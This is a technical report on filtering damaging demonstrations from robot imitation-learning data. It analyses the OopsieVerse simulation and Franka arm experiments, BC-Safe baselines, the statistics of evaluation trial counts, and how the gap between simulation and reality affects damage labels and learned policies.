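Timestep filtering keeps the useful segments of a damaging episode. If an operator grips the cereal box well and then knocks over a bottle at the shelf, the grasp stays in the data, which may matter when a task has only 60 or 90 recordings.

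Deleting only a short window before the damage can miss the decision that caused it, which may come much earlier. Balaji and colleagues call the method myopic when the window is short. A wineglass pushed off a shelf 1.2 metres high takes about half a second to reach the floor. At 20 commands a second, that is ten steps, so an eight-step window would delete moments when the glass was already in the air and keep the nudge. At 10 commands a second, the fall takes five steps, and the window would include the nudge. At either rate, the window would probably miss the operator's decision to steer left, which might have come seconds earlier.

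Deleting only the accident can also leave the policy with examples that lead it towards the wineglass but none for the moment just before contact, where it has to extrapolate. Episode filtering removes the approach as well, so the policy is less likely to reach that moment.

Timestep filtering can also miss slow damage. Suppose an operator wiping a counter presses slightly too hard, and the robot loses half a health point per recorded step. No eight-step window contains more than 4 points of damage, so timestep filtering keeps every step. After 11 steps, however, the robot's health has fallen to 94.5, so episode filtering deletes the whole episode.

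| | Episode filtering | Timestep filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes | The whole episode if any health score falls below 95 | Moments followed by more than 5 points of damage within eight steps |
| Keeps | Only episodes that stay at or above 95 throughout | Everything else, including the early part of damaging episodes |
| Main cost | Loses good grasps and rare layouts | Keeps early decisions that lead to damage |
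| Slow damage | Catches it once the total exceeds 5 points | Misses it if no window exceeds the limit |

Neither method has to be all-or-nothing. Deletion gives an episode a weight of zero in the training objective, and Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *SafeMIL*, also describe a softer version in which an episode's weight shrinks exponentially with its estimated cost:

$$w(\tau) = \exp\big(-C(\tau)/\beta\big)$$

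Here $C(\tau)$ is the episode's total discounted cost, and a smaller $\beta$ makes the penalty harsher. The method targets episodes that complete the task but cause damage. Soft weighting uses all the data, but the corridor example suggests that even a small weight on damaging episodes can matter if the policy has many chances to copy them.

### The simulated OopsieVerse experiment

Balaji and colleagues tested both filters on five simulated household tasks, each with its own hazard. Human operators gave the demonstrations, half with the ordinary camera view and half with live health bars on the screen that showed damage as it happened.

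| Task | Main hazard | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Shelve a cereal box | Knocking over or striking glass and bottles | 90 |
| Lift an egg | Crushing the egg | 90 |
| Add firewood to a lit fireplace | Overheating the robot | 60 |
| Pour water into a cup | Wetting a laptop | 60 |
| Wipe a countertop | Pressing the robot too hard against the counter | 60 |

These numbers come from the appendix and add up to 360. The main text gives totals of 90 in one place and 450 in another, so the size of the dataset is a little uncertain.

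For each task, the researchers trained flow-based policies on five versions of the data: all demonstrations, only those recorded with health bars, only those recorded without them, all demonstrations after episode filtering, and all demonstrations after timestep filtering. The policies received the robot's joint and gripper readings and images from three cameras. The simulator had already labelled the pixels belonging to each relevant object in these images, so the policies did not have to recognise objects such as a wineglass in ordinary photographs.

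They then ran each policy 30 times per task, randomly varying the objects' starting positions and sizes. The task completion rate counts every run that reached the goal, while the safe completion rate counts only those that reached it with every health score still above 95.

The countertop-wiping policy mentioned earlier, which always finished but did so safely in only 35% of runs, was trained on all demonstrations. The benchmark lists only the robot as damageable in that task, so the other runs typically ended with a clean counter and an arm that had pressed too hard. The 35% must be approximate, because 10 safe runs out of 30 would be 33% and 11 would be 37%. With so few runs, the true rate could be between about 20% and 55%, but the gap between completion and safe completion is too large to be chance.

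The shelving policy trained only on demonstrations recorded without health bars completed the task safely 13% of the time, or in about 4 runs out of 30.

Balaji and colleagues chart the remaining results and describe the pattern in words. On all five tasks, policies trained on all the data, or on the data recorded without health bars, often completed the task but did so safely much less often. Both filters substantially raised safe completion, as did training only on demonstrations recorded with health bars. Balaji and colleagues call the accompanying loss in task completion minimal. They do not say in the text which filter did better overall, and with 30 runs per policy, a moderate difference between the two would mean little.

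A plot of the shelving policies' routes supports the mechanism described above. In it, Balaji and colleagues compare the policy trained on episode-filtered data with the one trained without health bars. The unfiltered policy frequently pushed the box towards the fragile objects. The filtered policy's routes were more tightly bunched and mostly went to the right side of the shelf, where there were no fragile objects. The filtered policy therefore used the safer of two behaviour modes, or ways of doing the same task, more often.

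On the right side, the filtered policy often pushed against a paper bag, apparently the bag of flour in the scene. In DamageSim, a bag of flour loses health only when the forces on it add up to more than 1,500 newtons, so pushing it almost never counts as damage. Filtering steers the policy towards objects that the damage score rates as sturdy. That works well if the score is right about the bag, but if someone has given a delicate object the wrong parameters, the policy may learn to push against that too.

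The experiment used DamageSim and the same 95-point limit both to choose which episodes to delete and to judge which runs were safe, so it can't detect damage that the score misses. For example, the score largely ignores hard knocks to the robot, so a run in which the policy copies them still counts as safe.

Balaji and colleagues also do not report how many episodes survived the filter. If 80 of the 90 shelving demonstrations survived, a few bad episodes had caused most of the harm. If only 30 survived, the policy learned the task from a third of the data, which would be more impressive but would also make gaps in coverage more likely. Without this number, other developers can't estimate how many demonstrations to record so that enough remain after filtering.

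Deleting the same number of episodes at random, or training on an equally large set from each source, would also be a useful comparison. The filtered sets probably contain a higher share of the demonstrations recorded with health bars, since health bars were meant to make operators safer. Some of the benefit could come from those operators moving more carefully in ways the damage score does not measure.

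### An older test: cloning only the safe trajectories

Researchers were deleting unsafe episodes before cloning well before OopsieVerse. The method has long been a simple baseline in offline safe reinforcement learning, which trains controllers from stored recordings while trying to keep a measured cost below a limit. Liu and colleagues included it as BC-Safe in their 2023 benchmark of 38 simulated tasks, which has more than 75,000 recorded trajectories. BC-Safe clones only the trajectories whose total cost is within the limit, while BC-All clones all of them.

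The setting differs from household manipulation. Trained software agents, not people, produced the recordings, and the tasks involve simulated vehicles, drones and walking figures. Costs come from events such as exceeding a speed limit or entering a hazardous area, and a trajectory can incur some cost and still count as safe.

The table shows average results for the representative tasks that Liu and colleagues report in their main text. They scale reward so that 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest totals observed on each task. They divide cost by the cost limit, so a policy with a cost below 1 counts as safe.

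| Task group | Reward, BC-All | Reward, BC-Safe | Cost, BC-All | Cost, BC-Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gymnasium (15 tasks) | 0.34 | 0.27 | 2.30 | 0.60 |
| Bullet Safety Gym (5 tasks) | 0.57 | 0.48 | 3.35 | 0.84 |
| MetaDrive driving (3 tasks) | 0.49 | 0.20 | 2.09 | 1.20 |

BC-Safe kept its average cost within the limit on 19 of the 23 tasks, while BC-All did so on 6. BC-Safe usually earned less reward, and Liu and colleagues call it conservative. The amount of reward lost varied a lot, however. On a task where a two-legged walker must respect a speed limit, cost fell from 3.88 to 0.04 with no loss of reward.

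On the hardest of the three driving tasks, deletion raised cost from 1.80 to 3.25 times the limit and lowered reward from 0.42 to 0.17. Liu and colleagues do not explain this result. Deletion may have left too few trajectories, or removed the only ones that covered certain situations. Removing unsafe examples therefore doesn't always produce a safer policy, even when the cost labels are exact.

Two 2025 papers, *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* and *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, still include BC-Safe among their baselines. Haroon and Fleming tested it in September 2026 on 15 tasks from the same benchmark. BC-Safe kept average cost within the budget on 12 tasks, and BC-All did so on 2. Three methods that are more elaborate and also use full cost information stayed within it on 5, 4 and 2 tasks. On a simulated four-legged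 robot called Ant, BC-Safe reduced cost from 175 to 6, well under the budget of 20, while reward barely changed (from 2,876 to 2,871). On Hopper, a one-legged robot, it reduced cost from 131 to 18, but reward fell from 993 to 365.

Haroon and Fleming also trained policies on random selections of the same size as the safe subset, a control missing from the OopsieVerse experiment. These policies exceeded the budget on 14 of the 15 tasks, so the benefit of BC-Safe came from which trajectories it deleted, not from the smaller dataset.

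A version of BC-Safe that selects short segments rather than whole trajectories did poorly in Haroon and Fleming's tests, staying within the cost budget on only 2 of the 15 tasks, no more than BC-All. They argue that cutting up the data breaks the sequences of coordinated actions needed to avoid hazards. Timestep filtering did much better in OopsieVerse, perhaps because damage there often comes from one identifiable event, whereas cost in these tasks can build up over a long trajectory.

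Even policies trained on perfectly clean data were not reliably safe. Haroon and Fleming put the chance of an episode exceeding the cost budget at 62.7% for BC-All and 24.3% for BC-Safe, pooling episodes across all 15 tasks. On Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot task, BC-Safe averaged a cost of 37 against a budget of 20. One of their filters produced a Swimmer dataset in which only 14.5% of trajectories were unsafe, but the policy trained on it averaged 59. A policy trained on data from a less strict version of the filter, which kept more trajectories, averaged 15. Some of this may be chance, since Swimmer results varied widely between training runs, but it fits the idea that a filter can leave too little data to learn from.

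Haroon and Fleming attribute some of the remaining violations to the cut-off. A trajectory just inside the budget counts as fully safe, and a policy that imitates it imperfectly will sometimes slightly exceed the budget. Their own filter ranks trajectories by a learned safety score, so it favours those well inside the budget. It averaged a lower cost than BC-Safe on 9 of the 11 tasks where both were safe.

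DamageSim's treatment of fragile objects could cause the same problem more severely. An episode in which the load on a wineglass peaks at 14.9, barely under the threshold, passes the filter with a perfect health score, just like one with a load of 5. A policy that copies the firmer grip and overshoots by 10% will reach a load of 16.4 and destroy the glass. A curator could leave a margin by filtering on peak load, for example by deleting every episode in which the wineglass's load exceeds 10, but this would remove more demonstrations.

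## Did a policy trained on filtered data cause less damage on a real robot?

The deletion experiments that measured damage have so far taken place only in simulators. Balaji and colleagues also ran some of their policies on a physical robot, and those trained on filtered data did much less visible harm. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from deleting episodes.

### The OopsieVerse hardware test

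Balaji and colleagues tested two of the five simulated tasks, shelving the cereal box and pouring water near the laptop, on a Franka Panda research arm. They trained the policies on simulated demonstrations and transferred them directly to the arm. The policies received the arm's own readings and the positions of the objects, not the camera images used in the simulated experiment. The policies output small hand movements and commands to open or close the gripper.

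For each of the two tasks, the researchers compared a policy trained on episode-filtered data with a baseline policy trained on unfiltered demonstrations. Each policy had 10 trials, or 20 per method and 40 in total.

Real objects have no health score, so the researchers judged each trial by its visible outcome. The robot completed the shelving task if the box ended up on the shelf, and the pouring task if at least 10 millilitres of water, about two teaspoons, reached the cup. The researchers counted toppling a fragile object or spilling water on the laptop as unsafe, whether or not the robot completed the task.

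Balaji and colleagues give percentages for both tasks together. The table turns them into counts and adds 95% intervals, which the next part explains.

| Outcome | Filtered, of 20 trials | 95% interval | Baseline, of 20 trials | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 15 (75%) | 53–89% | 14 (70%) | 48–85% |
| Completed it safely | 13 (65%) | 43–82% | 1 (5%) | 1–24% |
| Behaved unsafely | 3 (15%) | 5–36% | 15 (75%) | 53–89% |

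If every completion that was not safe counted as unsafe, the baseline caused damage in 13 of its 14 completed trials and 2 of its 6 failures. The filtered policies caused damage in 2 of their 15 completed trials and 1 of their 5 failures. Both methods had 4 harmless failures, so almost all of the difference came from the filtered policies completing the task without damage more often. They did not avoid damage by hardly moving, which would also have lowered the count.

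The baseline often spilled water on the laptop or pushed over a fragile bottle. Balaji and colleagues write on their project page that the filtered policies poured farther from the laptop and made room for the cereal box by pushing a box of crackers instead of glass bottles.

The paper describes the result as a 60% reduction in the unsafe behaviour rate, which understates it. The rate fell from 75% to 15% with the filtered policies, a drop of 60 percentage points but a relative reduction of 80%.

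### What 20 trials can establish

A policy that does harm in 15% of trials in the long run won't do harm in exactly 3 of every 20. It might do none in one batch and 6 in the next. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from the observed results by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. With $k$ unsafe trials out of $n$ and $\hat{p} = k/n$, the Wilson method gives

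$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

The 95% Wilson interval is about 5% to 36% for 3 unsafe trials out of 20, and about 53% to 89% for 15 out of 20. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, recommends either the Wilson method or the exact Clopper–Pearson method when a rate is near 0 or 1, because the simpler textbook formula is unreliable there. The exact method gives slightly wider ranges here, 3% to 38% and 51% to 91%.

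Either way, the two ranges are far apart. If both methods were equally harmful, there would be about a 1 in 6,000 chance that 3 or fewer of the 18 unsafe trials would come from the filtered policies. The true difference in the rate of unsafe trials is probably between 30 and 77 percentage points.

Twenty trials per method can be enough to detect a large difference. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) tested a robot that cleaned up a spill with either a familiar towel and mug or unfamiliar ones. The robot succeeded in 80% of trials in one condition and 28% in the other, and their statistical tests detected that gap after 7 to 14 trials per condition.

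The evidence is weaker for the claim that filtering left task performance comparable. The filtered policies completed one more trial than the baseline, which is compatible with a true completion rate from about 22 percentage points lower to 31 points higher.

The results for each task are also uncertain, because Balaji and colleagues report only the totals. The baseline had 10 trials per task, so its 15 unsafe trials must include at least 5 on each. The filtered policies' 3 unsafe trials could all have come from one task. In the least favourable split, that task would have 3 unsafe trials with the filtered policies and 5 with the baseline, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, gives a margin of error of about 30 percentage points either way for 10 trials when the true rate is near 50%, and recommends at least 100 trials per task to draw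 conclusions about individual tasks.

### What did the baseline learn from?

The more serious problem is the choice of baseline. The baseline policies, which Balaji and colleagues call "without_live_feedback", were trained only on demonstrations recorded without health bars. The filtered data came from the full dataset, half of which was recorded with health bars.

Suppose the filter passed 40 of the 45 shelving demonstrations with health bars and 15 of the 45 without. (These numbers are invented, since the real ones are unpublished.) The filtered policy would then learn from 55 demonstrations, 73% of them from operators who could see damage as it happened, while the baseline would learn from 45, none from such operators. The policies would differ in the amount of data and in how the operators worked, as well as in whether the data contained damage.

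In simulation, health bars alone had raised safe completion without deleting any data, so some of the improvement on the real robot could come from better data collection. The baseline was also particularly weak. When Balaji and colleagues looked for a shelving policy to improve by reinforcement learning, they chose the one trained without health bars because it was the most likely to behave unsafely. A policy trained on all the data might have done less harm on the real robot, in which case the improvement due to the filter would be smaller.

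The project page contradicts the paper on this point. On the page, Balaji and colleagues say the baseline was trained on all the data, and they label its videos "Safe + Unsafe Data". If that is correct, both policies were trained on demonstrations from the same pool and the comparison is much cleaner, though the policies would still differ in how much data they were trained on.

Balaji and colleagues presented the paper at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in July 2026, and the version in the proceedings has the same baseline and figures as the preprint. The software documentation doesn't resolve the disagreement. OopsieVerse's *Quickstart* explains how to record, replay and score demonstrations, but not how to train the policies. OopsieVerse's task catalogue, *OopsieBench*, sorts example demonstrations by whether they are safe, not by whether the operator saw health bars.

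The paper's account is more likely to be right because it gives the exact training condition, and a figure caption repeats it. The project page also describes the shelving policy used for reinforcement learning as trained on the full dataset, although the paper's appendix explains why the researchers chose the one trained without health bars. The page's description of the hardware baseline may be simplified in the same way. Until Balaji and colleagues clarify this, the safest reading is that the experiment tested filtering and better data collection together.

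### Judging by eye, and the tasks left out

Balaji and colleagues do not report who judged the trials or whether the judges knew which policy was running. That knowledge could affect whether a judge calls a light bump against a bottle unsafe contact, though it would hardly affect the verdict on a bottle that fell over. The objects had no sensors, so judges might also have counted a hard knock as harmless if the bottle stayed standing. In the pouring task, a robot that poured 10 millilitres into the cup and spilled more than that on the table could count as a safe success if the laptop stayed dry.

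They also report no repeated training runs. Two policies trained on identical data can behave differently, because training starts from random network weights and processes the data in random order. The intervals above describe how particular policies would perform over more trials, and do not cover the variation from retraining. Testing a single training run is common in the field. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, notes that the robot benchmark The Colosseum used one training run and one evaluation run for each method it compared. Differences between training runs would have to be very large to produce a 60-point gap on their own, but they could easily change its size.

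The choice of tasks limits the conclusion more. In the shelf and laptop tasks, the danger depends mostly on where the arm goes, so a policy can avoid most of the harm by pouring from a different place or pushing a different object. Lifting an egg requires the right grip force, and wiping a counter the right pressure. Balaji and colleagues filtered demonstrations of both tasks in simulation but did not test either on the real arm. They also left out the firewood task.

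Strain on the arm from wiping would have been hard to judge by eye anyway. The hardware test is therefore evidence that filtering can help a real robot choose a safer route, but not that it makes the robot's grip or touch gentler.

### What a decisive test would need

A decisive test would start with one set of demonstrations and train policies on three versions of it:

- all the demonstrations
- the demonstrations that pass the damage filter
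- a random selection of the same size as the filtered set

Comparing the first two versions measures the practical effect of the filter. The random selection controls for dataset size, as it did in Haroon and Fleming's simulation experiments.

Using only demonstrations recorded without health bars would separate the effect of filtering from the effect of better data collection. Randomly deleting demonstrations from the mixed dataset would not, because that would leave the two kinds of recording roughly balanced, while the filter probably changes the balance. To keep both kinds, the researchers could filter each one separately and report the results separately.

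The order of the trials matters too. If a team tests one policy in the morning and another in the afternoon, the effect of a slightly shifted camera or an operator who has become better at resetting the shelf can be mistaken for a difference between the policies. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a protocol from a Toyota Research Institute team that avoids this. For each starting arrangement of the objects, the team runs all the policies in random order, and the evaluators don't know which policy is which. The team runs 50 trials per policy on each task and condition. According to the survey, it chose this number without deriving it.

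Blinding is harder when policies behave in recognisably different ways, such as always pouring far from the laptop. Measurements would make the results depend less on human judgement. Researchers could put accelerometers in the bottles, force sensors in a dummy egg and an absorbent pad on a dummy laptop, then weigh the pad after each trial. They could set the limits for unsafe readings before the first trial, so that nobody could adjust them after seeing the results.

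### How many trials to separate two policies

The number of trials depends on the size of the difference. For two unsafe rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ with average $\bar{p}$, a standard approximation for the number of trials per policy is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. *Physical AI* gives a figure of about 356 trials per policy for distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70%, which matches the formula. The table applies the formula to possible unsafe rates, keeping the filtered policy's rate at the observed 15%.

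| Unsafe rate without filtering | Unsafe rate with filtering | Trials per policy |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 15% | 10 |
| 45% | 15% | 36 |
| 30% | 15% | 121 |
| 25% | 15% | 250 |

The OopsieVerse test was therefore large enough to detect the difference it found. But if most of that difference came from better data collection, and filtering alone only reduced the unsafe rate from 30% to 15%, 20 trials per method would probably be too few to detect the effect of filtering.

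These numbers assume independent trials. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of factory tasks, warns against treating jobs within one continuous run as independent, because each job depends on the state left by earlier ones and the results would look more certain than they are. Trials of the same trained policy have a similar problem if the question is whether a way of preparing data works in general. If $k$ trained policies each get $m$ trials, the results are worth about

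$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k\,m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent trials, where $\rho$ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between training runs. Suppose $\rho$ is 0.05, which for unsafe rates around 30% means that training runs typically differ from their average by about 10 points. (This value is invented.) Five trained policies could then never be worth more than 100 independent trials, however often the robot ran them, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ approaches $k/\rho$ as $m$ grows.

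Training many policies and running each a few times is better. Thirty policies per version of the dataset, with five trials each, would give as much information as 125 independent trials, enough to distinguish 30% from 15%. Three versions would require 450 robot trials per task, or about 22 hours at three minutes per trial. Correcting for two comparisons, filtered data against all data and against random deletion, would raise the number to about 540. That is many more than 40, but a well-equipped laboratory could run them.

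Researchers can save some of this effort by stopping early when the answer is clear, but they need a test designed for that. Applying an ordinary test after every few trials and stopping at the first significant result raises the chance of a false alarm. Snyder and colleagues designed a test that spreads the allowed risk of a false alarm over all the planned trials, so evaluators can check results as they go. The test can also end without showing which policy is better, as it did when two VLAs put a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of 100 trials each.

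Graded measurements can reduce the number of trials further than pass/fail results can. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed tests of five tasks on real robots, with up to 500 trials in total. Stopping early reduced the number to 376 with pass/fail results and to 286 with partial credit for completed subtasks. In an apple-cutting task, 50 pass/fail trials per policy were not enough to distinguish the two policies, while partial credit distinguished them after 29. A damage test could similarly measure the weight of water on the laptop or the peak force on a bottle. Researchers would still need to count breakages, because a policy with a lower average force might occasionally squeeze much harder.

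### How many trials to show that a robot is safe

A test can show that filtering reduces damage without showing that the filtered policy is safe enough to use. That depends mainly on how often the policy behaves unsafely. In the OopsieVerse test, the filtered policies still behaved unsafely in 3 of 20 trials, and even 20 trials with no unsafe behavior would have left considerable doubt about their safety.

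A policy that does harm with probability $p$ in each independent trial has a probability of $(1-p)^n$ of completing $n$ trials without harm. For $p = 0.14$ and $n = 20$, this is about 5%, so twenty harmless trials are compatible with a true harm rate near 14%. *Physical AI* gives a slightly more cautious bound for 20 successes out of 20, a true success rate of at least 83.2%, because it uses a two-sided interval.

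To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the researchers would need

$$0.99^{\,n} \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge 299$$

harmless trials. If they plan in advance to allow one unsafe trial, they need 473. Even a rate of 1% may be too high at home, since a robot that puts away ten things a day would do harm about once every ten days.

Simulation might reduce the number of physical trials needed. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) investigates whether a small number of real trials and many simulated ones can support valid conclusions about real performance. Using this approach to measure damage would require enough real trials with measured outcomes to estimate how often the simulator mispredicts breakage.

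Even 299 harmless trials would support a claim only about the conditions tested. If the shelf always held the same three bottles in similar positions, the result would be weak evidence of how safely the robot would handle a crowded shelf with a vase on it.

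## How does the gap between simulation and reality limit the transfer?

Balaji and colleagues used a simulator to record demonstrations, score damage and train policies, and used the real arm only for the final trials. The sim-to-real gap, meaning the differences between a simulator and the physical world, can therefore affect both the filtering and the trained policy. If the simulated damage scores don't match what would break in reality, the filter deletes the wrong episodes. Even if it deletes the right ones, the policy may behave differently on a real arm.

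### Contact forces and friction

DamageSim relies on the contact forces that the simulator calculates, and these are least reliable for impacts. When a robot hand knocks a real glass, the contact may last only about a millisecond. Simulators for household robots usually treat objects as rigid and advance in steps of a few milliseconds or more, so they have to fit the whole collision into one step or a handful. The change in speed can be realistic even when the force is not, because the average force depends on how long the collision lasts:

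$$\bar{F} = \frac{m\,\Delta v}{\Delta t}$$

A change in simulator settings could give the same knock a different damage label. Suppose a hand sets a 200-gram wineglass moving at half a metre per second, and the simulator completes the collision in one step. At 60 steps per second, the average force is 6 newtons, which is below DamageSim's threshold of 15, so the glass stays intact. At 240 steps per second, the force is 24 newtons, and the glass loses all its health. A real collision lasting one millisecond would average 100 newtons. These figures are only illustrative, because simulators soften contacts in different ways.

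If a simulator halved every force, it would do little harm, because a curator could halve the threshold and delete the same episodes. Errors that vary with the kind of contact are worse. If the simulator halves the force of knocks but gets squeezes right, it records a 20-newton knock as 10 newtons, less than a 12-newton squeeze, and no single threshold can delete the knock and keep the squeeze. DamageSim's separate weights for the two directions of force could correct part of this, but only if the curator knew the size of the error.

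DamageSim runs on two physics engines, so replaying the same motions in both would be an easy way to check the labels. Balaji and colleagues do not report such a comparison. Some evidence suggests that switching simulators affects task success. In *TUCO*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained policies for the simulator MuJoCo on a fixed set of MuJoCo demonstrations plus thousands from another simulator, IsaacSim. Adding all the IsaacSim demonstrations helped on one task, helped slightly on another and made the policy worse on a third. The simulators differed in both their physics and what the policy observed, so physics may explain only part of this.

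Friction causes a different problem. Two fingers can hold an object of weight $W$ only if each presses with a force of at least

$$N = \frac{W}{2\mu}$$

where $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction. A full wine bottle weighs about 12 newtons. With a simulated $\mu$ of 0.8, each finger has to press with 7.5 newtons, and with a real $\mu$ of 0.4, with 15. An operator who grips the simulated bottle with 10 newtons gives a clean demonstration, but a robot that copies the grip drops the real bottle. A damage filter would not catch this, and might make it more common, because deleting the hardest grips leaves a higher share of grips with little force to spare.

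### What the robot sees

A policy trained on simulated images must handle unfamiliar lighting, reflections and textures when it moves to a real robot. The OopsieVerse hardware test largely avoided this problem because the policies received the positions and orientations of the objects and the arm's own readings, not images. Balaji and colleagues do not say how they measured the positions of the real objects. A two-centimetre error could cause a collision if the arm's route passes one centimetre from a bottle, but would hardly matter if it passes ten centimetres away.

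The object positions given to the policy also identify each object. A robot working from images would first have to distinguish a glass bottle from a sturdier object that it can safely push. But a policy that receives only a list of tracked objects has no way to avoid a vase that someone has added to the shelf.

Point clouds, which are sets of 3D positions measured by a depth camera, are a compromise between images and object positions. *SafeMimic* (Bahety, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) uses them because they differ less between simulation and reality than colour images do. But depth cameras often fail to register clear glass, which is a serious weakness for a robot that must avoid wineglasses.

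Errors in perception affect only what the robot does. The damage labels are unaffected, because the simulator knows exactly where everything is.

### Delay, stiffness and object properties

A simulated arm may respond almost immediately, while a real one has to wait for cameras, computation and motors. If the hand moves at 20 centimetres per second, it travels two centimetres further than intended during a delay of a tenth of a second. An operator who stops the simulated hand one centimetre from a bottle has recorded an episode without damage, but the same commands could knock over a real bottle. Deleting near misses as well as collisions would give some protection, and this is easy in simulation because the simulator can calculate the smallest distance between the robot and each fragile object.

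Stiffness determines how hard the arm pushes when something blocks it. Balaji and colleagues used a controller that turns each commanded hand position into joint torques, so the arm behaves roughly like a spring stretched between the hand and its target:

$$F = K\,\Delta x$$

If the policy commands a position five centimetres below the surface of a worktop, the arm presses down with 50 newtons at a stiffness $K$ of 1,000 newtons per metre, and with 100 newtons at a stiffness of 2,000. DamageSim starts to count damage to the robot at a load of about 70 newtons. Engineers can choose the same nominal stiffness for the simulated and real arms, but friction in the real joints and flexing in the gripper still change the force.

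The objects also differ. A half-full bottle tips at a different angle from the solid one in a simulator, and real water splashes in ways that simulated droplets may not. Developers often vary masses, sizes and friction at random during training so that the policy does not depend on one set of values. A curator could label episodes in a similar way, by replaying each one with several plausible values and keeping it only if nothing breaks in any replay. This would discard some careful episodes in which the glass breaks only at the most fragile setting.

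### Operators in a simulator

People may also handle simulated objects differently from real ones. They can't feel the objects, they judge depth from a screen, and they know that nothing real will break. The health bars in OopsieVerse made demonstrations safer, so operators' care depends at least partly on what the simulator shows them. Balaji and colleagues recorded all their demonstrations in simulation, so their results can't show how the same people would have handled real glasses. If simulation makes operators more careless, a filter has to remove more of the data they record.

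### Is it easier to avoid a glass than to hold one gently?

These differences suggest that a policy's ability to avoid fragile objects should transfer to a real robot more easily than its ability to touch them gently. Avoidance depends mostly on positions, which simulators represent well, and a robot can leave several centimetres to spare. Gentle contact allows much smaller errors. If a gripper closes one millimetre too far on an object with a stiffness of 10 newtons per millimetre, it presses 10 newtons harder, which is enough by itself to break the light bulb in the packing task described earlier.

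The OopsieVerse hardware test supports only half of this hypothesis, because both of its tasks depended mainly on where the arm went rather than on how gently it pressed.

#### Safety predictors trained in simulation

*SafeMimic* offers some evidence that warnings about excessive force can carry over too. In this system, a mobile robot watches a single video of a person doing a chore and then tries movements similar to the person's. Before each movement, several neural networks estimate the probability that it will go wrong, each for one kind of failure. The kinds are collisions of the arm or base, reaching a joint limit, excessive force at the wrist, losing the grip and dropping an object. The overall risk of action $a$ in state $s$ is the highest of these estimates:

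$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = \max_i Q_i(s,a)$$

The robot samples candidate movements and chooses the one with the lowest risk. If every candidate is too risky, it reverses its last movement and tries something else.

Bahety and colleagues trained the predictors entirely in simulation, on random actions and on deliberately distorted actions from a motion planner. They then used the predictors on a real Tiago++ robot without further training, in five trials of each of seven tasks. A person watching the robot flagged unsafe actions.

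| Method | Unsafe actions on the real robot |
|---|---|
| Copy the person's movements | 13.4% |
| Explore similar movements | 14.2% |
| Clone only the safe simulated actions | 10.8% |
| Clone only the successful simulated episodes | 9.5% |
| Copy the person's movements, with predictors | 0.5% |
| Explore similar movements, with predictors (SafeMimic) | 0.6% |

During exploration, the predictors reduced the share of unsafe actions by 13.6 percentage points to 0.6%, a relative reduction of 96%. Even at that rate, a run of 100 actions would have a 45% chance of including at least one unsafe action, if actions were independent.

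The two cloned policies are closer to the subject of this report. Training on only the safe simulated actions is a form of timestep filtering, and the resulting policy still acted unsafely about once in every nine actions on the real robot. Bahety and colleagues say the cloned policies were unreliable at the tasks because the simulated data was noisy and there was too little of it to train a good policy, though it was enough to train the predictors. They did not clone a policy from unfiltered data, so their results don't show whether filtering helped. The cloned policies also had an easier test, because the researchers supplied successful navigation and grasping, and the policies controlled only placing, opening and closing.

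The evidence on force is encouraging but indirect. One task was wiping a whiteboard, which requires steady pressure, and the robot's wrist sensor measured real forces. However, predicting that a movement will exceed a force limit is easier than producing the right force. The unsafe rates also combine all kinds of failure, so excessive force may have been rare from the start.

#### A simulator rebuilt from photographs

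Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*, reduced the visual gap by building a simulator from 100 photographs of the real workspace. They used Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many soft coloured blobs that a computer can draw from any viewpoint. The model took about 20 minutes to make.

The policy had learned from 45 demonstrations in which a person guided the real arm by hand. In the rebuilt scene, Ahmed and Begum ran this policy about 500 times per task while shifting the objects by up to 5 centimetres, turning them by up to 30 degrees and adding noise. About 40% of the runs failed, which gave the researchers examples of failure without risking the real arm.

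From these runs they trained a function that scores each action the policy proposes. A network combines three measures into a momentary score $h$: whether the object is in view, whether it looks familiar and whether the hand is well placed to grasp it. A single bad moment can ruin a run, so the long-term score is based on the worst moment ahead, not on a sum:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) = \min\big(h(s_t,a_t),\; \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1}, \pi(s_{t+1}))\big)$$

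Here $\gamma$ is 0.99, so moments further in the future count slightly less. If the score falls below zero on the real robot, the system adjusts the action in small steps until the score is no longer negative.

With this monitor, the policy succeeded in all 50 real trials on each of two tasks, picking up a particular sweet and moving an object to a bowl, compared with 20% to 25% of trials without it. A true success rate as low as about 93% is compatible with 50 successes in a row. One of the baseline figures looks like a rounding or reporting error, since 25.0% of 50 trials is 12.5.

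In *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum use "safety" to mean completing the task, and they did not measure force or breakage. Their rebuilt scene reproduces how things look and how the arm moves, but contact and friction occur only on the real robot. DamageSim would need a physics engine to supply contact forces before it could score episodes in a scene like this, so better images alone would not improve the damage labels.

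Ahmed and Begum also report that the simulator predicted success for 8% of the grasps that failed in reality. They suggest that their safety score may slightly overstate safety near contact. This supports the hypothesis that contact transfers to reality less well than avoidance, but they give no comparable error rate for collisions.

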